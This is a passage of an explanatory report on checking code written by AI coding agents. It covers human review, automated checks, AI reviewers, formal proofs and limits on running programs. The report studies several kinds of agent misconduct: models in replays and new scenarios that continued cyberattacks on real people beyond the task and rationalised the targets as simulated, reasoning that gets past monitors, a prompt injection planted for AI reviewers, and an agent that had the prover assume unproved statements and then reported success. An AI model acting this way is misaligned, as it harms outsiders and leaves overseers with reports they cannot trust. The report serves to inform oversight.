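The researchers ran 225 continuations per model, 25 at each of nine levels of clarification. They counted a model as continuing the attack if it completed, attempted or prepared for a harmful action against the maintainer. Across ten models, this happened in 42% of continuations.

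With about four clarifications in the summary, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack was harmful and out of scope, but its behaviour did not change. It continued the attack in every sample, even with all 16 clarifications. When the researchers added an explicit instruction not to attack, it continued in only 3 of 25 samples. That is a large improvement, but an agent that disregards such an instruction 12% of the time is still alarming. Operators would normally put the rule in the system or user prompt, where it might carry more weight than in a summary.

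These results make it hard to explain the attack as a simple factual mistake. With enough clarifications, the model could identify the maintainer as a real person when asked, but it still attacked when it resumed the task. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest that its alignment training may have worked better for direct questions than for long, difficult tasks. They could not test this because they lacked detailed information about the training.

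Anthropic's Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, also frequently continued the attack in circumstances where they answered that it would harm real people. Opus 5.5, a newer Anthropic model, never continued. The size of the gap between the models' answers and actions depended on the question. When the researchers asked only whether the maintainer was real, the gap was clear only in Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and Opus 5.

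### Reasons for believing the targets were simulated

Mythos 5 often gave reasons for believing that the maintainer was part of the exercise, and many of them were bad. It inferred that the maintainer was an AI agent because the repository contained a file of instructions for Claude Code, but a human developer who uses Claude Code would have the same file. It also argued that the maintainer couldn't be a stranger because a proper exercise would never involve attacking one. This argument assumes that the attack was part of the exercise, which is what the model was trying to establish.

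Järviniemi and colleagues listed 15 kinds of clearly invalid justification and counted how often each model used them. Mythos 5 used the most. Every invalid justification they observed supported the conclusion that the maintainer was simulated, which also made the attack acceptable. If the errors had been random, some would presumably have supported the opposite conclusion.

The longer Mythos 5 spent on the attack, the more often it stated that the maintainer was simulated. The researchers had another model examine the tool results from 25 of these runs to see whether new evidence could explain the trend. The results were evidence against the maintainer being connected to the test in 18 runs, and evidence for it in only one.

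Järviniemi and colleagues call this "motivated reasoning" and think the likely motive was finishing the task. Lack of ability is a less plausible explanation, since other, less capable Anthropic models made fewer of these errors. The direct evidence about motive is limited, though, because it comes mostly from the models' own reasoning and answers. Depending on the model, only 11–57% of the runs that continued the attack contained explicit reasoning about harm to real people or systems.

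### A hundred new scenarios

The replays all began in the middle of one unusual attack. To test whether models would start such attacks themselves, the researchers generated 100 simulated cybersecurity challenges. Each began with a summary of failed attempts and offered opportunities to target people outside the task. The researchers recorded how far each model went, from investigating an outsider to trying to deliver malicious code.

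| Model | Runs | Tried to deliver malicious code | Main reason in its reasoning for holding back |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 500 | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra | 300 | 32% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 4.8 | 200 | 8% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 500 | 7% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Opus 5 | 500 | 1% | Harmful or out of scope |
| Mythos 5.1 | 300 | 0.3% | Harmful or out of scope |
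| Opus 5.5 | 300 | 0% | Harmful or out of scope |
| GPT-5.5 | 500 | 0% | Practical obstacles |

Six of the eight models tried to deliver malicious code at least once, so the July incident was not a one-off caused by a badly written prompt. However, the rates apply only to difficult hacking challenges that had already gone wrong.

The zeros for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 mean different things. Opus 5.5 mostly rejected the attack as harmful or out of scope. GPT-5.5 mostly reasoned that it wouldn't work, and it often continued the attack in the replay, where it was already under way. A more capable version of GPT-5.5 with the same inclinations might do worse. The figure for Opus 4.8 may also be too low, because the model ran out of space for text before finishing 153 of its 200 runs.

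Newer Anthropic models did much better than Mythos 5. Constantin reports that newer models also began the attack far less often in Anthropic's own replays. This is encouraging, but the newer models were also much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their alignment, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently when it doesn't suspect one, and the researchers could not separate this effect from a real improvement.

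GPT-6 Astra correctly described its tool results as fabricated in 89% of its runs. It might have been more careful if it had believed that real people were involved. Its attacks still broke the rules of the task, and the July incident is a reason not to dismiss them, because Mythos 5 had also described its targets as simulated when they were real.

### Reasoning as evidence of intent

Companies often use a second model to read an agent's reasoning and flag anything suspicious. An agent can get past this kind of monitor without trying to hide anything if it gives a bad justification that the monitor accepts. In one incident in Anthropic's evaluations, the company's monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5, because the model presented its attack as legitimate in its reasoning. To catch the attack, the monitor would have needed to check that justification against the facts.

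An engineer investigating the salary log has the same problem. The agent might have written in its reasoning that the log is temporary or that the salaries are invented, and either statement could be a mistake or an excuse. A better test, based on the replays, is to repeat the task in an isolated environment, first without the suspicious bug report and then with a clear statement that the salaries are real. To do this, the company must have kept the prompts, the files the agent read and its tool calls. If the leak disappears when the bug report is removed, that suggests an injection. If the leak continues after the agent has correctly answered that the log would expose real people's pay, the company should stop treating it as an ordinary bug.

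## What human code review can establish

An engineer who reviews the payroll job before its first run usually has only the pull request, which contains the changed lines, the agent's description of them and the test results. The reviewer must infer everything else, including how the job will behave when it runs overnight with the real password and why the agent wrote it as it did. An engineer investigating a leak can replay the agent's task under different conditions and compare the results.

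### What the pull request leaves out

| What the engineer wants to know | What the pull request contains | What the engineer must infer |
|---|---|---|
| What the job reads | The text of the database query | What the columns really hold, and what else the job's account can reach |
| Whether it works | Test results on invented rows | How it handles real records, with their gaps and errors |
| Where the data goes | The name of a folder or log | Who can open that folder or log |
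| What outside code it runs | The names of the libraries | What those libraries do with the job's permissions |
| Why a line is there | The agent's description | Whether the description is accurate and complete |

A reviewer who reads the pull request carefully can see that one line copies each employee's salary into a log. But the pull request doesn't show who can open the log, because that depends on the company's servers. An engineer who wrongly assumes the log is private could fail to object to the line, however carefully they read it.

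The test results have the same weakness as tests on OpenSAFELY's dummy data. A passed test is no evidence that the nightly run can handle an employee with no department unless someone thought to include one in the invented data.

The agent's purpose is even harder to judge, because the agent wrote both the pull request description and the comments in the code. Reviewers can compare the description with the code, and they seem to notice some mismatches. *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For* (Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues, 2026) cites a finding that projects are less likely to accept agents' pull requests with misleading descriptions, and take longer to merge those they do accept.

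The finance team's original request is a better standard because the agent didn't write it. The team asked for total pay by department, which does not require a log of individual salaries. An engineer who has read the request could object to the log without knowing who can open it or why the agent added it.

### How often reviewers notice security flaws

*Less is More* (Braz, Aeberhard and colleagues, 2022) describes an online experiment with a planted flaw similar to the salary log. The researchers asked 150 people, most of them working software engineers, to review a code change with two vulnerabilities. The code logged an error message containing sensitive user data, and it protected passwords with MD5, an old method that attackers can break. One of four groups received no instructions about security. The researchers asked the other three to look for security issues and gave two of them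 a checklist.

| Instructions | Reviewers | Found the logged data | Found the weak password protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| None about security | 33 | 1 (3%) | 7 (21%) |
| Look for security issues | 41 | 19 (46%) | 25 (61%) |
| The same, with a checklist of 22 items | 35 | 16 (46%) | 20 (57%) |
| The same, with 7 items chosen for this change | 41 | 19 (46%) | 28 (68%) |

The only person who noticed the logged data without instructions worked for a bank that emails its staff warnings about this kind of logging. Others said they had focused on things like structure and readability. Three people who missed the weak password protection said finding it was not their responsibility, and one of them assumed there would be a separate security assessment.

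Asking reviewers to look for security issues greatly improved detection, and the checklists added nothing that the researchers could distinguish from chance. A company could ask the same of its payroll reviewer with almost no effort. But even among the reviewers who were asked, more than half missed the logged data. One participant who noticed it pointed out that its seriousness depended on who could open the logs compared with who could open the database. The payroll pull request doesn't include that information.

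Reviewers also do better with flaws that have a familiar form. *Why Don't Developers Detect Improper Input Validation?* (Braz, Fregnan and colleagues, 2021) reports an earlier experiment in which 146 people reviewed a feature for managing employees' vacations, about 140 lines long. Eighty of them received a version open to SQL injection, a well-known vulnerability in which text from a user can alter a database command, and 52 (65%) found it. The other 66 received code that accepted a number without checking its limits, so a user could benefit by entering a negative one. Only 14 (21%) found that flaw.

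The researchers then warned everyone that the code contained a vulnerability, without naming it, and let those who had missed it look again. Another 20 people found the vulnerability in the code they were reviewing, and 60 still did not. The salary log would probably be closer to the second flaw than the first, because writing to a log is normal and the problem is only what is logged and who can read it.

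Neither experiment could measure how often reviewers reject sound code, because every participant received a change with a planted flaw. That rate matters because a reviewer who objected to everything would catch every flaw but also block all sound code. Both experiments date from before coding agents were common. The participants did not know the code or the organisation, so a payroll engineer might do better. But the flaws imitated ordinary mistakes, and someone writing a backdoor would try to make it harder to see.

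In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) tested whether reviewers are more careful with code they believe an AI wrote. They tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. People had written all the code, but the researchers labelled some passages as the work of a language model. Reviewers looked at the labelled passages for longer, by up to 60% for complex code. The distance their eyes jumped between points, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, hardly changed. The researchers did not measure how many faults reviewers found, so we don't know whether the extra time helped.

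The labels also included the prompt that had supposedly produced the code. Fourteen of the 32 reviewers used the prompt, either as a requirement to check the code against or as background. That is a reason to attach the finance team's request to the payroll pull request, since few reviewers would otherwise look for it.

In a larger experiment, Singh and colleagues asked 385 developers whether to accept a proposed code revision, varying its complexity and whether a label named a human or an AI as its author. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) reports that the label had no statistically supported effect, while greater complexity led developers to accept more incorrect revisions. So a company would probably gain more from keeping agents' changes small and simple than from labelling them.

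Developers can accept insecure advice even after a specific warning about it. Naiakshina, Yardim and Serafini (2025), in *Exploring the Impact of Intervention Methods on Developers’ Security Behavior*, gave 76 freelance developers a password-storage task and, in three of four conditions, an AI assistant that recommended MD5. Of those who received a notice that the recommendation was insecure, 32% accepted it anyway, mistakenly believing it was safe. These developers were writing code, not reviewing it, but they had been told far more about the flaw than a reviewer usually knows.

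When an agent writes the code, the review may also be the first time anyone thinks about security. *From Preventive to Reactive* (2026) describes how developers who use AI assistants now tend to consider security while reviewing code, not while writing it as they used to. Security therefore depends more on review, but in the 2022 experiment almost nobody reviewing code noticed exposed data unless someone had asked them to look for security issues.

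### Volume and attention

Reviewers in these experiments had one change or a handful of files to read, but a company that relies on agents may have far more to review. In its October 2026 filing for a stock market listing, Anthropic disclosed that Claude had written more than 90% of the contributions to its codebase in September, a figure also reported in LeMagIT's *90 % du code de Claude est désormais écrit par Claude* (2026). 金融界's *Anthropic披露，2026年9月其代码库超90%贡献内容由Claude编写* (2026), which covers an amended version of the filing, reports that the company's average engineer contributed over 45 times as much code per day in the third quarter as in 2024.

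The amount of code is a crude measure of work, and the two figures do not include how much of it people read. But if an engineer's daily output took a colleague 20 minutes to review in 2024, 45 times as much would take 15 hours at the same speed. A company in that position has to read faster, read a smaller share of the code, or have software do some of the reading.

Claude Code originally asked users for permission before it wrote files, ran commands or used the network, and Anthropic found that they approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the requests may have been harmless, so this figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. But Anthropic also found that users paid less attention to each prompt as the number grew, which it calls approval fatigue. In response, it put the agent in a sandbox where many actions no longer needed permission, and the number of prompts fell by 84%.

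The 93% approval rate for permission prompts isn't an estimate of how often reviewers approve agents' code, because the tasks differ. A prompt interrupts a user who is trying to get something done, and the user decides on one action that will happen immediately. A reviewer considers a whole change, usually written for someone else, and can spend an hour on it, run it or ask for a smaller one. Reviewers could plausibly develop the same fatigue, though, since an engineer who has approved forty harmless changes this week has little reason to expect the next one to be bad.

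Duma and colleagues examined 33,596 pull requests that coding agents had opened in fairly popular GitHub projects. They found no recorded review for 61% of them. AI tools alone reviewed most of the rest, and people took part in reviewing only 16% of the total.

The comparison with human authors is more complicated than these numbers make it look. Agent-written code appears neglected, but the results were different for pull requests that people wrote in some of the same projects.

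| In projects with both kinds of author | Written by agents | Written by people |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests | 9,616 | 5,574 |
| Recorded review of any kind | 71% | 65% |
| Review in which a person took part | 30% | 31% |
| Review by people alone | 6% | 17% |

People helped review about three in ten pull requests, whether an agent or a person wrote them. Agents' pull requests were slightly more likely than people's to get any review, mostly because of AI reviewers. So the low overall figure comes largely from the other projects, where about three-quarters of agents' pull requests had no recorded review. Some of those projects may have only one developer.

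The content of the human comments differed more. On agents' pull requests in the shared projects, 26% of the human comments were instructions to an AI tool, such as an order to fix a failed check, compared with 2% on pull requests by people. Such a comment can improve the code, but it doesn't show that its author has judged the whole change. The counts may miss an engineer who read the code carefully and approved it without comment, but they also include brief remarks such as "thanks". Some of the unreviewed changes may never have entered the project.

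In a survey of 239 practitioners in 31 countries by Rahman and colleagues, 61% said they required more evidence for AI-written pull requests than for those written by people. If some doubt remained, 44% said they would block an AI-written change, compared with 19% for a human-written one. These answers may not reflect how they actually review code, because Khojah and colleagues found a gap between what reviewers intended to do and what they did.

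Agents have reduced the effort of writing code more than the effort of reviewing it. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (Rahman, Alam and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review for AI-generated code than for human code. Overloaded reviewers may abandon code rather than approve too much of it. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) summarises earlier work in which projects accepted agents' pull requests less often than people's, and merged large ones less often than small ones. Abandonment by the reviewer was one of the most common reasons for rejection. An abandoned payroll job would harm nobody, but the finance team would still want its report, so somebody would soon be under pressure to approve a job that produces it.

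### Separation of duties

Separation of duties is the rule that no one may complete a sensitive action alone. A payroll office might have one clerk add new employees and another approve the payments, so that neither can pay a fake employee without the other's help. Many software projects apply this rule by requiring someone other than the author to approve each change.

A coding agent makes it less obvious who the author is. The employee who gave it the task may have dictated the details, so that employee's approval would not be independent. GitHub prevents this by barring whoever asked Copilot for a pull request from approving it. The rule is particularly important because Copilot takes instructions only from people with write permission, who are also the people most likely to be able to approve changes. Microsoft adds that every Copilot commit names the developer who assigned the task as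 a co-author.

The XZ Utils backdoor shows what can happen when no second person has to approve a change. Nealon (2025), in *Beneath the Mask*, notes that the account behind it, Jia Tan, merged the backdoored version itself. A rule against merging one's own changes would have forced the attacker to get someone else's approval for that version, though Lasse Collin, the project's original maintainer, already trusted Jia Tan and might have given it.

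Small projects often cannot follow a rule that requires several people to review code. At a September 2024 industry meeting on software supply chain security, described in *S3C2 Summit 2024-09* (2025), a participant objected that such review does not work for most open source packages because they have only one or two active maintainers. A company with a payroll department can follow the rule more easily, though a small team may have only one engineer who understands the payroll system.

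Separation of duties protects against one dishonest, careless or deceived person if the second person judges independently. It can't supply knowledge that neither of them has. *SeRe* (2026) cites an analysis of 3,126 open source projects in which thorough review was associated with fewer vulnerabilities, while the number of reviewers made little difference. For the payroll job, the best second person might be whoever runs the server, because that person knows who can open the log. A second engineer with the same view of the pull request would probably miss what the first one missed.

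### How far to rely on review

When code is reviewed, the company has a person who decided to accept it and can later explain why. This matters more when the author is an agent, which may have no memory of the task and cannot take responsibility for maintaining the code. In the survey, 29% of practitioners named unclear ownership as a reason to pause the review of an AI-written change, twice the share for human-written changes. Projects have started to address this concern in their rules. Rahman and colleagues cite a count that found 118 AI policies among the 1,000 most popular GitHub repositories. Of those policies, 78% allowed AI-assisted contributions and 74% required human involvement.

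Review can also find problems before they do damage. *Software Security during Modern Code Review* (2022) reports that OWASP has described security-focused review as probably the most effective way to find security bugs early. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, a maintainer recognised an agent's malicious code and rejected it. Participants at the 2024 meeting regarded human review as the usual way to find malicious changes, because they knew of no reliable automatic method.

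That last argument supports using review but gives little evidence of how well it works. The maintainer in July faced an unusual contribution from a stranger, which a member of the public had also found suspicious. The payroll engineer would be reading routine work from an agent whose earlier changes had been fine. The XZ Utils case is closer to the payroll engineer's, and that project's review did not catch the backdoor. AI control researchers, who study how to use code from a model that may be untrustworthy, have found that oversight reduces the risk but does not remove it.

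A company should therefore require review and still assume that some flaws will pass. It can help reviewers catch more of them by keeping changes small, attaching the original request, asking explicitly about exposed data and choosing a reviewer who knows the server. In the salary example, it could also restrict who can open the job's logs, so that most of the company couldn't see the salaries even if every reviewer missed the line that logs them.

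## What automated checks can establish

A company can run software checks on every change its agents produce, and the checks stay equally thorough as the number of changes grows. GitHub's *Configure Copilot coding agent’s validation tools* (2026) lists the checks that GitHub runs on Copilot's code before Copilot requests a review: the project's own tests, its linter (a program that flags poor style and common slips) and four other tools. The table shows how they apply to the faulty payroll job, which copies every salary into a log that half the company can open.

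| Check | What it looks for | Result for the salary log |
|---|---|---|
| The project's tests | Wrong results on chosen inputs | Passes, unless a test examines the log |
| Linter | Poor style and common slips | Passes |
| CodeQL | Code that matches known kinds of vulnerability | Passes, unless a rule treats salaries as sensitive |
| Advisory Database | New libraries with known vulnerabilities | Passes, because the log needs no new library |
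| Secret scanning | Text that looks like a key or token | Passes, because a salary is neither |
| Copilot code review | Anything an AI model considers a problem | May object |

GitHub's *Copilot coding agent now automatically validates code security and quality* explains that if a check finds a problem, Copilot tries to fix it and describes what it did in the pull request's summary. The checks are on by default, but a repository's administrators can switch off individual ones. In June 2026 GitHub extended the security checks to other companies' agents, including Claude and Codex. GitHub's *Security validation for third-party coding agents* (2026) reports that the checks had prevented "hundreds" of potential leaks and vulnerabilities since October 2025. GitHub does not report how many flaws the checks missed, so their detection rate can't be calculated from this figure.

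### Tests

A test establishes whether code produces an expected result on a particular input. Passing it is no evidence about untested inputs or unchecked effects, such as what the code writes to a log.

*The Prover Is the Judge* (Philipp, 2026) describes a case at secunet, a German security company where coding agents wrote cryptographic software. One routine was correct only for the smallest of several key sizes. It passed the official tests for that size, and only the tests for the larger sizes exposed the mistake.

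It also matters who writes the tests. Philipp warns that if one agent writes both the code and the tests, a single mistaken assumption can shape both, and the tests will still pass. If the payroll agent wrongly assumes that part-time staff don't belong in the report, its code will leave them out and its tests will check that they are absent. At secunet, the agents' programs were checked independently by having them exchange messages with established software that other people had written. The finance team could similarly compare the job's first report with last month's accounts.

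Software can also generate the inputs, a technique called fuzzing, and can try millions that no person would think of. But a fuzzer mostly detects failures with an obvious sign, such as a crash, so it can easily miss a job that writes salaries to a log without crashing.

### Static analysis

Static analysis examines code without running it. A tool such as CodeQL checks the code against a set of rules. A typical rule matches any path by which text from an outsider could reach a database command. Static analysis covers paths that no test runs, but it doesn't report a flaw that matches no rule.

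*LLM-based Vulnerability Detection at Project Scale* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested CodeQL and other tools on 265 known vulnerabilities. CodeQL found 14% of those in Java programs, while two general coding agents, Codex and Claude Code, found 64% and 82%. Many of CodeQL's misses involved project-specific functions that its standard rules did not cover. When the researchers supplied a list of each project's functions for reserving and releasing memory, CodeQL found 28 of 50 memory leaks instead of 3. A company could likewise add a rule that salaries must never reach a log, which would probably catch the faulty line, but somebody would have to think of the rule beforehand.

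Li and colleagues also ran the tools on current versions of 24 open source projects and modules, and estimated the share of warnings that were wrong.

| Tool | Wrong warnings, C and C++ | Wrong warnings, Java |
|---|---|---|
| CodeQL | 86% | 77% |
| Claude Code | 74% | 82% |
| Codex | 9% | 32% |

In one project, CodeQL produced 6,345 warnings, and 4,827 of them came from a single coding habit that was safe in that project. Codex did much better, though it averaged only one or two warnings per project. Codex also labelled most of the warnings as right or wrong, which may have favoured its own warnings. When people checked a sample of those labels, 94% were correct.

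### Rice's theorem

Better rules would help, but no analyser can be right about every program, as Henry Gordon Rice proved in 1951. Rice's theorem applies to any yes-or-no question about what a program does when it runs, as opposed to how its text looks, unless the answer is the same for every program. No method can answer such a question correctly for all programs.

No checker can determine, for every program, whether it ever writes a salary to the log. If one could, it could also be used to determine whether any program, P, ever finishes. We could build a new program that runs P, discards its output, and then writes a salary to the log. The new program would write a salary only if P finished, so checking it for salary writes would show whether P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can determine this for every program.

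The payroll company may still be able to use an automated checker, because the theorem only rules out a method that gives the right answer for every possible program, and the company needs an answer for one. A checker can work well if it is allowed to return "don't know" for some programs. It can also err consistently on the safe side, for instance by rejecting any job that passes a salary to anything except the function that adds up totals. Such a checker would reject some harmless jobs, much as Miller's bounds on authority overestimate what a program can do.

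The company can also restrict the programs it accepts. If the job must be written in a small language with no command for writing to a log, the program cannot write to one. Or the company can require the author to supply a proof with the code, since checking a proof is mechanical even when finding one is hard.

### AI reviewers

An AI reviewer is a model that reads the proposed change, its description and usually the rest of the repository, then assesses the change. Because it doesn't depend on fixed rules, it can flag a flaw that nobody anticipated. For example, it might flag a report on department totals that logs individual salaries unnecessarily. But its assessment can be wrong, and may differ if it reviews the same change again.

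*Can Agentic Code Review Catch Vulnerabilities Before They Are Merged?* (Yang, Yang et al., 2026) tested eight models on 265 real code changes, each of which had introduced a vulnerability into software such as Firefox or OpenSSL. A model got credit for a change only if it explained the cause of the flaw. Grok 4.6 scored highest, at 78%, but was statistically tied with GPT-6 sol, GLM 5.3 and Claude Opus 5.5. The lowest score was 32.5%, and 23 flaws were missed by all eight models.

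In 68% of the misses, the model reported a problem in a file that contained the flaw but described a different problem. Models did worse when the cause of the flaw was spread over several files. The flaws were honest mistakes by human developers, so the results may not carry over to backdoors.

*Evaluating LLM Security Review Agents with Operationally Sourced Ground Truth* (Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri, 2026) reports lower scores for three somewhat older models on 40 pull requests that had introduced flaws into Airbnb's own code. With Airbnb's production prompt, GPT-5.5 found 52% of the flaws, Claude Sonnet 4.6 found 32% and Claude Opus 4.7 found 18%. The prompt included an instruction to prefer missing a theoretical problem to raising a false alarm, which probably lowered all three scores. Opus 4.7 opened no files and reported no problems on 12 of the 40 pull requests. In another case, Sonnet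 4.6 noticed code that bypassed an authorisation check but described it only as unconventional.

Neither study measured false alarms, but *From Verdict to Diagnosis* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) did. It used vulnerable changes, reconstructed mostly from later repairs, and fully repaired versions of many of them. The paper's own review tool, PRGuard, running on GPT-5.5, blocked 43 of 63 vulnerable changes and wrongly blocked 5 of 50 repaired ones. On DeepSeek v4-pro, it blocked 49 vulnerable changes and 4 repaired ones.

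*Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* (2026), which argues for specialised security models, reports much higher false-alarm rates for general models judging single functions. An isolated function may lack the context needed to show that it is safe.

| Study | What the models reviewed | Flaws detected | Sound code wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yang and colleagues | 265 changes to large open source projects | 32.5–78% | Not measured |
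| Khurana and Liman-Tinguiri | 40 changes at Airbnb | 18–52% | Not measured |
| Chen and colleagues | 63 vulnerable and 50 repaired changes | 68% or 78% | 10% or 8% |
| *Are Frontier LLMs Ready for Cybersecurity?* | Single functions | Not comparable | 15–46% |

An automated reviewer can also block a bad change for the wrong reason. Of 31 vulnerable changes, the commercial reviewer CodeRabbit blocked 24 but identified the actual flaw in only 16. Fixing only the reported problem in the other blocked changes would have left the actual flaw in place. CodeRabbit identified none of the seven flaws whose evidence lay outside the changed files. The salary log is harder still to check, because the list of people who can open it may not be in the repository.

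Unlike a test, an AI reviewer can be influenced by the comments and descriptions that the code's author wrote. In the July 2026 incident at AISI, the agent left a prompt injection for any AI assistant that might read its contributions. PRGuard treats everything in a pull request as untrusted, but Chen and colleagues accept that injected text could still bias its judgement. GitHub's *Application card* warns that Copilot's reviewer may miss problems in large or complex changes and report problems that don't exist. It advises companies to have people review the code carefully as well.

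### One malicious change in 10,000

Even a good checker produces mostly false alarms if the thing it looks for is rare. The numbers here are illustrative. Suppose a company's agents submit 10,000 changes, one of which is malicious, and a checker catches 90% of malicious changes and wrongly flags 2% of the others. The expected number of flags is

1 × 0.90 + 9,999 × 0.02 ≈ 201.

On average, 0.9 of those roughly 200 flags point to a malicious change, or about one in 223. An engineer would need 67 hours to investigate them all at 20 minutes each, and there would still be a 10% chance that the malicious change had not been flagged.

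At the rates PRGuard achieved on DeepSeek, the same 10,000 changes would produce about 800 flags, of which roughly one in 1,030 would be real. This estimate is probably too pessimistic, because the sound changes in that test were repairs to security-sensitive code, which must be harder to clear than a typical change.

The company has two obvious ways to reduce false alarms. It can use a narrower check, such as one that flags only changes that send data to a new outside address. Or it can sort changes by risk and apply the original check only to those that touch payroll, passwords or the build pipeline.

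| Arrangement | Chance of catching the malicious change | Expected flags | Flags per real one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original check on all 10,000 changes | 90% | 201 | 223 |
| Narrower check that catches 50% and wrongly flags 0.1% | 50% | 10.5 | 21 |
| Original check on the 500 riskiest changes, assuming an 80% chance that the malicious one is among them | 72% | 10.7 | 15 |

Both arrangements cut the work by about 95%, and both make the malicious change more likely to get through. Sorting by risk looks better here, but that depends entirely on the assumed 80%. Sorting by risk would fail against an author who knew which changes the company considered safe.

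By the same calculation, a flag is much more likely to be correct when the check is for ordinary flaws. If 100 of the 10,000 changes contained an accidental vulnerability, the original checker would raise about 288 flags, and nearly a third would be real. GitHub has the agent deal with the findings itself, which makes sense for such flaws because it saves people time. But if the agent had planted a flaw deliberately, it would be the one receiving the warning, so a company worried about that should also send each finding to someone else.

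### Formal proof

A formal proof establishes that, under some assumptions, a program meets a specification written in a mathematical language on every possible input, which no number of tests can do. Such proofs used to take too much work for most software, but agents can now write them. At secunet, a junior developer took about six weeks to write and prove one encryption module, while an agent did a comparable one with about six hours of human supervision.

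The secunet collection has about 78,000 lines of code, almost all written by agents. The prover verified all 49,280 statements that the proofs required. For most modules, those statements covered only run-time errors, such as reading outside the permitted memory. Only a few modules are proved to compute the right result.

The collection still contained defects. The agent's program for secure remote login combined two values in the wrong order when it created encryption keys. Every proof succeeded because nobody had specified the order. The mistake showed up when the program tried to exchange encrypted data with OpenSSH, which most servers use for remote login.

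The specification problem is that a program can meet its formal specification without doing what was intended. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) states that a checked proof establishes correctness "relative to the formal contract and its assumptions". *claimcheck* (2026) gives the example of a sorting program whose specification requires only that the output be in increasing order, which a program that always returns an empty list would satisfy.

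A natural specification for the payroll job is that the report contains the correct total for each department. The job with the salary log meets this specification. A proof would exclude the log only if the specification also limited the job's other effects, such as by requiring it to write only to the report file. That requirement is much simpler than a full description of the job. It would exclude the salary log whether the agent wrote it by accident or on purpose, without anyone having to foresee the particular line of code.

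Someone still has to check that the specification is right, especially if an agent wrote it. The tool described in *claimcheck* has a model translate the specification back into English without seeing the original request, so the translation can contain only what the specification requires. A finance manager could then compare the translation with what the team asked for.

People also have to check that the agent proved what it reports. Early in the secunet project, an agent that could not prove some statements instructed the prover to assume them, and then reported success. A human reviewer noticed, and Philipp forbade the practice. The agent later excluded whole sections of code from the proof instead. Philipp could not ban that completely, because the proof has to leave out some code, such as the part that handles network connections.

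When the proofs are sound, the results can be impressive. Ten agents built and proved a version of zlib, a widely used compression library. One of the main theorems is that, for any data x smaller than a gigabyte,

decompress(compress(x)) = x.

On its own, that theorem would also hold for a program that left the data unchanged. kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attempt to break the library with another agent and 105 million fuzzing runs. The runs found no memory errors in the proved code. They found one bug in the code that reads archive files, which nobody had tried to prove correct, and a more serious one in the runtime of Lean, the language the agents used to write the library. Every Lean program relies on that runtime, and every proof about a Lean program assumes that the runtime works.

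### From source code to the running program

Reviews, static analysis and most proofs apply to source code, but the payroll server runs a compiled program. Philipp lists this among the remaining risks at secunet, because a bug in the compiler could invalidate a proof that is correct for the source.

Ken Thompson, one of the creators of Unix, described in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust* how a compromised compiler could add a backdoor whenever it compiled a particular program. It could also add the same behaviour to any new version of itself that it compiled. The source code of both the program and the compiler would then be clean, so reading it wouldn't reveal the backdoor.

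*Fully Countering Trusting Trust through Diverse Double-Compiling* (Wheeler, 2009) describes a way to test whether a suspect compiler matches its source code, using a second compiler from an unrelated origin.

1. Use T to compile s. The result, A₁, should behave as s describes, though it will differ from A internally because T translates code in its own way.
2. Use A₁ to compile s again. Call the result A₂.
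3. Use A to compile s, and compare the output with A₂ bit by bit.

If A corresponds to its source, s, then A and A₁ behave identically, so they produce identical output when they compile the same source. A difference needs investigation, though the cause may be harmless, such as a date that the compiler inserts. A match shows that A corresponds to s, provided T does not contain the same backdoor. It doesn't show that s is safe, so somebody still has to read it.

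Reproducible builds apply a similar comparison to ordinary programs. Developers remove dates and other accidental differences from the build process, so that the same source and tools always produce the same file. Several parties can then build the payroll job on separate machines and compare the results, and an attacker would have to compromise all the machines in the same way to escape notice. The parties must start from the source that people reviewed. Part of the XZ Utils backdoor was only in the release packages, so rebuilding from those would have reproduced it. If the parties all use the same compromised compiler, their results will match even though every copy is compromised. Wheeler's method addresses this case.

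Rebuilding everything takes effort, so many companies rely on signed build records instead. The build pipeline records the source version it used, the tools it ran and the file it produced, then signs the record with a key the agent cannot reach. The payroll server can then refuse any program without a valid record. This prevents someone from swapping the program after the build, but an attacker who controlled the pipeline could sign a false record. If the engineer missed the line that logs salaries, the record will still be valid, because the server is running the code the engineer approved.

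## Limiting what the finished program can do

A company can limit what a program reads, changes and sends while it runs. These limits can still prevent harm if a payroll job that logs salaries gets past every reviewer and automated check. They work the same way whether a coding agent, an employee or an outside supplier wrote the code.

### The confinement problem

Lampson (1973), in *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, considered a customer who runs somebody else's program on private data. The customer can restrict the program to the data it needs, but it may still do its job badly or pass the data to the program's owner. Lampson called the task of preventing such leaks the confinement problem, a name Saltzer and Schroeder also used.

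The payroll job poses the same problem, with the company as the customer and the coding agent as the outside programmer. The main difference is that Lampson worried about data reaching the service's owner, whereas the payroll job does harm if it shows salaries to anyone who shouldn't see them, including colleagues who open the log.

The strictest rule would forbid the program to call any other program. Lampson rejected this as impractical, since even routine requests to the operating system count as calls. He proposed instead letting a confined program call only programs that the customer trusts or has also confined. For the payroll job, his rule would apply to the logging software and every outside library the agent included.

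Lampson described three kinds of channel through which a program can leak data: storage that others can read, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which nobody intended to carry information. The salary log is a storage channel, and the payroll report is a legitimate one. Lampson wanted the customer to determine what goes into legitimate channels, and the company can approximate this by fixing the report's format in advance.

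Lampson also noticed that customers can see the wrong results when a service does its job badly, but a leak usually leaves no sign. He knew of no general technical remedy for bad work except certifying the program. He had more hope of preventing leaks, and most of the limits below also work better against leaks than against bad work.

### Six limits on the payroll job

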